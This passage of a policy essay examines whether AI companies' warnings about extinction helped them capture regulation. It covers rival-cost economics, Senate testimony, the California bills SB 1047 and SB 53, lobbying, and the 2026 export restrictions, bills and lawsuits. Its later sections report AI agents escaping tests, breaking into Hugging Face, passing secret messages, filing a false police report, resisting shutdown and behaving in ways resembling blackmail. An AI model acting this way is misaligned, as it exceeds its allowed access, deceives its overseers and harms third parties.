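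Usually the rule costs the leading firm something too. Salop and Scheffman imagine a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more without selling less. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ increase in leader's average cost > 1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

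Here σ is the leader's market share, ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 percent, and εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms expand when the price rises 1 percent. If the leader has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1, and εₛ is 2, then the right-hand side is 2.25. The leader would therefore gain from a rule that costs it $1 per customer only if the rule costs its rivals more than $2.25 for each additional customer.

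Safety rules fit this model imperfectly. A company has to write the same risk report whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so most of the expense is a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost gives a small firm no reason to raise its prices, so it helps the leader mainly by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting.

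A safety law could strongly favour large AI companies over small ones. Suppose it requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and paperwork. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million, and many startups could not survive the expense. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would spare them this cost.

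| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $350 billion | 0.006% | 0.006% |

With the exemption, the startup instead has a small advantage over the $10 billion company. But a company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would spend all of the additional $20 million on compliance, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold. Among the companies that have to comply, the biggest still bears the lightest burden relative to its revenue. The details of a threshold therefore matter much more to the capture theory than the tone of the preceding warning.

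A company that wants a rule for selfish reasons needs better arguments than its own profits, and sincere campaigners can supply them. Bruce Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described such alliances in 1983. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell illegal liquor when the legal sellers are shut. Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he had first expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it, and that people in the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

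The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies this theory to AI. It treats safety advocates, most of them sincere, as the Baptists and the large AI companies as the bootleggers. The companies might well want the government to slow down their competitors, because competition is fierce. The lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023.

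This shows that capture would be tempting, but not that anyone has attempted it. The institute would prefer private bodies and insurers to govern AI instead of the state, and many AI companies would like that even more than a rule that hurt their rivals. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors who would benefit from having no regulation at all.

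### What OpenAI asked for

The best evidence for the theory is the Senate hearing at which Altman testified in May 2023. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall representatives of large corporations ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful AI systems. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

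Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records Altman telling Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he would prefer to define it by abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. He wanted startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the line to work under a different framework.

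Altman also raised the danger of regulatory capture before anyone accused him of it. When asked what could go wrong with a new agency, he said "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, then used the term "regulatory capture" and agreed with everything Altman had said.

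That is the opposite of what a company trying to crush startups would ask for. A skeptic can still find support for the theory in the hearing. When Senator Cory Booker asked about industry concentration, Altman said that having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch. A startup would also have needed a license just as it became able to compete with OpenAI. And the proposal made Altman look responsible while placing no burden on OpenAI in 2023, because the license was for systems that did not yet exist.

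His written requests were vaguer. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. He wanted a wide range of experts and organizations to help set and update the standards. He was much less specific about liability, which could have cost the company money, telling Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer and would love to work on it together.

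Most of the document was about benefits and ordinary precautions. It described a tutoring program, a service for blind people, and a pool installer with dyslexia who used AI to write the emails that helped him win a $260,000 contract. Altman also wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks", so OpenAI sent both messages even at the hearing best known for a warning.

OpenAI's requests in Europe were less ambiguous. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI successfully argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", a category with strict legal requirements. OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft in September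 2022 at the request of European policymakers and that it supported the Act's aims.

OpenAI did what businesses usually do and asked for an exemption from the "high risk" category. If it had wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors, that category would have been an excellent choice, since small developers would have had the most trouble complying. People who follow AI policy closely seem to expect companies to seek lighter rules. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none, and companies using regulation against their competitors came up in only three interviews.

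One of those three experts said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is persuasive for the largest models but less so for cheap competitors such as China's DeepSeek, which surprised the industry a year after the interviews.

### Two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to what the warnings seemed to call for. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would also have needed to be able to switch off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). To prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction,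 the bill would have imposed a form of liability on them (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Meta had never signed the extinction statement, but Altman and the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed it fifteen months before the bill passed. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic was somewhat more favorable. In July it asked for amendments that would, among other things, keep the state from penalizing a company before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

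SB 1047 could have hurt some small companies. A startup with no revenue can raise enough money to train a $100 million model, and the bill would have covered it because the threshold was based on training costs. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the bill also covered outside developers who spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model. But most of the burden would have fallen on the largest companies, which lobbied hard against it.

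Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". A law that followed his reasoning would have placed more of the burden on small developers. Under the capture theory, incumbents should have wanted such a law because it would raise their rivals' costs, but they were fighting to have no law at all.

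SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, was milder. It requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

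Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the company's co-founder, about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted startups, that Anthropic had tens of thousands of them as customers, and that it preferred a single federal standard.

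Amodei has the stronger argument. The revenue threshold removes the burden from the companies Sacks was worried about, while the law still covers Anthropic and its much larger competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $350 billion in revenue in 2024. A $20 million compliance program would have cost Anthropic about 0.4 percent of its revenue, some seventy times Alphabet's share, though complying with SB 53 probably costs much less than $20 million. Supporting the law would therefore have been a poor way for Anthropic to put its richest rival at a disadvantage.

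Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role in state AI legislation. The R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year. Many dealt with deepfakes, hiring or children's use of chatbots, and legislators hardly needed Anthropic's warnings to worry about those issues.

A more plausible version of his charge comes from a former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. The staffer thought a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to spend money to catch up and it would not. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed. It could therefore gain a little if a less careful competitor, such as Elon Musk's xAI, had to hire more safety staff. Whether that would be capture depends on whether the extra hiring would make the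 public better off, and most people who worry about AI would think it would.

Anthropic has a clearer interest in another policy it supports, strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits raise costs for Chinese competitors, including several that give their models away. But they help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, and Amodei's main argument for them is that authoritarian governments could gain a military advantage, which people can accept without believing that AI might cause extinction.

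### Growth, China and campaign money

By 2025 much of the industry was making a different case to lawmakers. Altman returned to the Senate on May 8 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) still gave OpenAI's mission as making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. But he and executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD now urged Congress to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman did not want ill-considered rules to leave American companies "slowed down". He told the senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous, although he had proposed something fairly close to that two years earlier. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

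OpenAI had set out its requests that March in a submission to the White House. It wanted federal protection from state AI laws, the freedom to train its models on copyrighted material, and government support for building data centers. It argued throughout that AI would bring prosperity and that China might otherwise get ahead. In its submission the same month, Anthropic also warned about China and asked for much more electricity, but it wanted the government to test powerful models for threats to national security.

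The argument about China was not new. Altman said in 2023 that slowing American industry might let China make faster progress, and one expert told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that companies regularly used an "AI arms race" as a reason to avoid regulation. The argument is effective because a legislator who accepts it will see delaying a safety law as a service to the country.

The industry also has far more money than its critics. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and 85 percent of them worked for industry. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying. Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbied on many subjects besides AI.

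Campaign spending was larger still. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own funds and planned to spend $65 million, mostly on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. At that point, the two efforts against strict rules had about nine times as much money as Anthropic had given. If warnings were the industry's preferred way to get favourable laws, more of its political money would probably support the rules the warnings call for.

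The industry's wins were mixed. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In July his administration published a plan to speed up permits for data centers and remove regulations that slowed AI down. New York passed a safety law based partly on the same concerns as California's, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53 before she signed it in December, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. By the fall of 2026 Trump was arguing that AI companies should regulate themselves.

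The industry's greatest defeat was over state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The motion came from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted states to be able to protect musicians and children. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not itself repeal any of them.

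Talk of growth and competition may not have produced these victories. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, months before Leading the Future existed, and his party generally dislikes regulation. Still, the companies that asked for less regulation got more of what they wanted from Washington than Anthropic, which asked for some. Anthropic got a California law it liked, though the law mainly gave it new duties. It also faced a public accusation from the White House, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

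Warnings may still have helped the companies in ways less visible than a favorable law. Fortune credits the Senate hearing of May 2023 with making Altman a world figure, although he had already discussed AI with the president and vice president earlier that month. Some of the firms may also have prevented harsher rules. R Street Institute suggests that companies try to shape legislation partly because they expect something worse if they stay away, and SB 53 is less burdensome than SB 1047. But the friendly hearing of 2025 showed that the head of any important company can also get access to lawmakers by talking about jobs and cures.

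### Whether talk of extinction distracts lawmakers

Companies could also benefit if their warnings kept lawmakers busy with the wrong problem. AlgorithmWatch argues that in the spring of 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened the companies' profits. It says that by talking about future catastrophes, executives could make these problems look small and present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. It also points out that neither a 2016 United States government report nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

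The speech is good evidence that the statement reached the top of European politics, but much weaker evidence that von der Leyen lost interest in anything else. The AI Act that Europe adopted in 2024 still bans some uses of AI and regulates others that can discriminate against people, such as hiring and lending. It also gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft, so if the companies meant to escape the Act by talking about catastrophe, they ended up with more obligations. It was November 2025 before the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, and it justified the postponement by the need for simpler regulation and a more competitive economy.

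*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of the distraction argument. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their bills. The second is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

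They find both premises poorly supported. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. As for dominance by executives, the extinction statement had many signers from universities and civil society who had nothing to sell. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a side in this dispute.)

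The legislative record is better evidence than either argument. At the 2023 hearing where Altman asked for licenses, senators questioned him about election misinformation, songwriters' copyrights, local newspapers, privacy and child safety. Near the end, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, called that appropriate, and asked them to make some time for future ones. Biden's executive order that October, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities.

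California is an even clearer case, because its legislators were debating a bill about catastrophes and bills about present harms at the same time. Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophic harm, and wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed bill, told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that this was "not science fiction at all".

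There is some evidence on the other side. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 devoted three of its four discussions of risk to extreme dangers and only one to democracy, rights and fairness. Its organizers said that other international bodies were already handling those subjects. This was true, but a summit of world leaders gets more attention than most of those bodies. It is also impossible to know what legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Congress might have agreed on a privacy law, though it had failed to for many years before ChatGPT.

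Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that newspaper headlines about extinction do not make ordinary readers care less about present harms, and legislators appear to be no easier to distract. In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, but most of their examples did not involve extinction. For example, companies direct attention to chatbots and image generators and away from police and military uses, or move an argument into technical details that only their own engineers understand. The race with China is also a much safer subject than extinction for a company that wants no new law, because a lawmaker who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to regulate it.

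## Restrictions and lawsuits that followed warnings

In 2026 American officials restricted and sued AI companies that had been calling their technology dangerous for years. The warnings hurt the companies only if officials would have done less without them. The officials may instead have been reacting to what a model could do, which they could have learned by testing it, or to damage that a model had already done.

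### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

In early June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. As De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models up to thirty days before release. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, Trump could not lawfully have required licenses unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

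The government soon used an existing statute to restrict exports. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter," which tells a single company that it needs a license for exports that the general rules might otherwise allow. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person, including foreigners on its own staff, use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

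Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 days before. According to the Brennan Center (2026), Fable was the public version of Mythos 5, which had a more restricted release. The company took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. They came back on July 1, after nineteen days.

On the day the order arrived, TechCrunch reported the view that Anthropic's own warnings had backfired. That view has some merit. The government's stated worry was *jailbreaking*, the use of prompts to get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that rival models shared it, according to the German broadcaster DW. But jailbreaking is alarming only if the safeguards are holding back something dangerous, and Anthropic had been saying since April that its Mythos line was exceptionally good at breaking into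 software, a claim officials could cite to justify the order.

The immediate cause, however, seems to have been a reported flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and criticizes the government for using no formal test or agreed threshold. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, which also suggests that officials were worried about the flaw. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that nobody had explained which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

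OpenAI's experience that month suggests that saying less would not have protected Anthropic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI had also issued danger warnings, but it had spent the previous year asking Washington for light regulation. The government still restricted it within two weeks of restricting Anthropic, so the models' abilities were probably the main reason for both restrictions.

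Anthropic still got the harsher treatment, since it had to withdraw products already in use. Its warnings may have contributed to this by annoying officials instead of frightening them. David Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering eight months earlier, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the order came from safety concerns or from a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. The government did not publish its letter, and its motive remains uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

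The order drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). It arguably gave Anthropic free publicity, because the government had in effect declared Fable too powerful for foreigners, but Anthropic could not sell Fable while the publicity lasted.

The framework for early access then became harder to refuse. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes it as licensing in practice. A company can decline to take part,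 but it knows the Commerce Department can take its best product off the market with a letter.

This differs greatly from the license that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, which would have used a threshold and standards that outside experts helped to set. A secret threshold is harder for a company to plan around than a published one, and the burden has so far fallen on the leading laboratories, so this is a poor example of incumbents using fear to hold back smaller rivals.

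### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

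Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that somebody could easily modify to do so, and any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Few people would object to banning the third category. The first could cover models already on sale, depending on how many tasks count as a broad range, and could therefore end the companies' existing business.

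The bill's sponsors rely heavily on what the companies have said. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI executives, by their own account, only partly understand what they are building and are losing control of it. The announcement also quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and cites similar commitments that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. The sponsors say that the bill holds the companies to these commitments.

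They rely just as heavily on the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the announcement quotes some of the agents' secret messages. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, presents the bill as a response to such security failures. Jacob Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted the bill, because he left Anthropic five days after the announcement.

An earlier bill helps separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in. In March, four months before the break-in, Sanders drafted a moratorium on building new data centers that would last until Congress passed AI safeguards. The first finding in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. The accompanying announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, names the leaders.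 Elon Musk had said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition.

Legislators, then, did not need an incident to use the companies' warnings against them. Sanders would probably have opposed the companies even if they had talked only about cures, since he has campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades and calls the heads of AI companies oligarchs. The warnings more likely affected how much he could ask for. Twenty-year prison sentences, which his office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, would be difficult to justify by pointing to electricity bills. They are easier to justify when the people building the technology have said it might kill everyone, and those people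 are badly placed to call him an alarmist.

So far this has done the companies little harm, because neither bill has become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the ban had, but that Sanders had found an audience for much more aggressive policy.

### Foreseeable harm and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general also acted after the Hugging Face attack. In August, Steve Marshall of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), his office blamed the attack on a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16.

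A danger warning could matter in such a case because of *foreseeability*, which comes mostly from negligence law. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused an injury. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this general kind. The defendant need not have predicted the details. A company that tests hacking agents on a badly sealed network should expect them to break into somebody's computers, even if it can't predict whose.

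In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced the question of care to a short formula. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that constant monitoring of a test would cost $2 million and would remove a 10 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful company would pay for the monitoring. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula shows why a plaintiff would like to have the defendant's own estimate of P or L on record.

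California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He did not sue for negligence, but his reasoning is similar. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction that serves the company. Richard Seymour had made nearly the same criticism from the left, but Bonta uses it to argue that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did.

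The complaint uses the company's warnings. In its fourth paragraph, Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about cyberattacks that use AI for almost ten years, though he doesn't quote any of those warnings there. A few paragraphs later, he quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future.

These statements help Bonta, but he has better evidence. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A court could decide that OpenAI should have expected a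 cyberattack even if it had never warned anyone about them, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have known. OpenAI's private messages could also come out during the case.

OpenAI's reassurances may do it more damage than its warnings. Bonta says the company misled the public by claiming that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A warning without such a promise would be hard to call deceptive. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI on June 1 over harm to users of ChatGPT. His suit includes a claim of negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). He also faults OpenAI for warning too little, accusing it of "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation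 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, but the total is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. The two entities would together owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. Bonta also wants the company to surrender its profits from the disputed practices and to change how it works, which could matter more than the fines.

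A private lawsuit filed four days earlier uses extinction warnings much more. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also quote Amodei's 25 percent figure and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and add that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong".

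Courts usually exclude secondhand statements as hearsay, but a plaintiff can use a defendant's own words against it, so every interview an executive gives is potential evidence. The risk of extinction is still hard to sue over, because damages compensate people for injuries they have already suffered. These plaintiffs therefore want a court order to stop the companies' conduct, and they begin with actual incidents, such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

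Talking less about extinction did not keep Meta out of this suit. The company never signed the 2023 statement, and the plaintiffs could quote only a mild remark by Mark Zuckerberg about "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence". The plaintiffs' quotations show what lawyers find useful in a complaint, which often includes material a judge would not accept as proof.

### The reward for disclosing danger to investors

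On November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The warning appeared in an amended registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The consumer groups included it among the quotations in their complaint on November 12.

Anthropic could hardly have left such risks out. American law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue if the registration statement misstates or omits an important fact. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the importance of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. An investor who took Evan Hubinger's estimate literally would want to know about it, since it implies at least a 10 percent chance of losing the whole investment within a decade. The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that understating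 the danger might be riskier than describing it, because a current Anthropic scientist would be on record contradicting the company.

Someone harmed by a model can cite a company's warning as proof that it knew of the danger, while the company can cite the same warning to defend itself against shareholders who lost money in the disaster. A warning protects the company less if the event has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of people's data as only a possibility after Cambridge Analytica had already misused it.

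In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor with "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring down civilization. Anthropic's actual filing used similar language, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that phrase from a draft in late September, and it remained in the prospectus the company made public on October 26.

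According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. It also conceded that capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. The filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

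The law required those 93 pages, but the founders could have written only about medicine in their letter in the same filing, so the letter is better evidence of how Anthropic wants to sell itself. Ortutay quotes their statement that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". The founders add that they started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers.

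Anthropic also listed its reputation for caution among the risks in its IPO filing, telling investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The filing does not name Trump, but Axios thought the meaning was clear, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), and added that the company had no plans to change its behavior. A prospectus mentions many things that never happen, so this doesn't show that the cost is large. Still, the company had lost its best models for nineteen days that summer, and it acknowledged to investors that its safety positions could lose it money.

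The warning did not deter investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price. As with Anthropic's earlier valuation, there is no way to tell whether the warning helped.

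### Local votes against data centers

Some of the restrictions that took effect had little to do with warnings of extinction. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. Political Wire reported the results in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

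Sanders's bill to stop the same kind of construction begins by warning of catastrophe. Local campaigners won with arguments that would be just as strong if AI turned out to be harmless.

Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so some voters may also have been afraid of AI. Researchers could test this by asking residents how they would vote on an ordinary factory that used as much water and power as the data center. If opposition were just as strong, the companies' warnings would have contributed little to it, and cheaper electricity would probably win more votes than a more optimistic message about AI.

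## Which companies warn, and when

AI companies can commission private polls and question their own investors, so they probably know more than outsiders about what they gain by warning of extinction. If most of them avoid the subject, they presumably expect such warnings to do them more harm than good. If the others tend to warn just before raising money, they may expect investors to like it.

### The executives who were not worried

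In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction, to test a popular theory that Big Tech had spread the fear for its own benefit. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of extinction, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had done so for about a decade. Most of the others had dismissed or avoided the idea.

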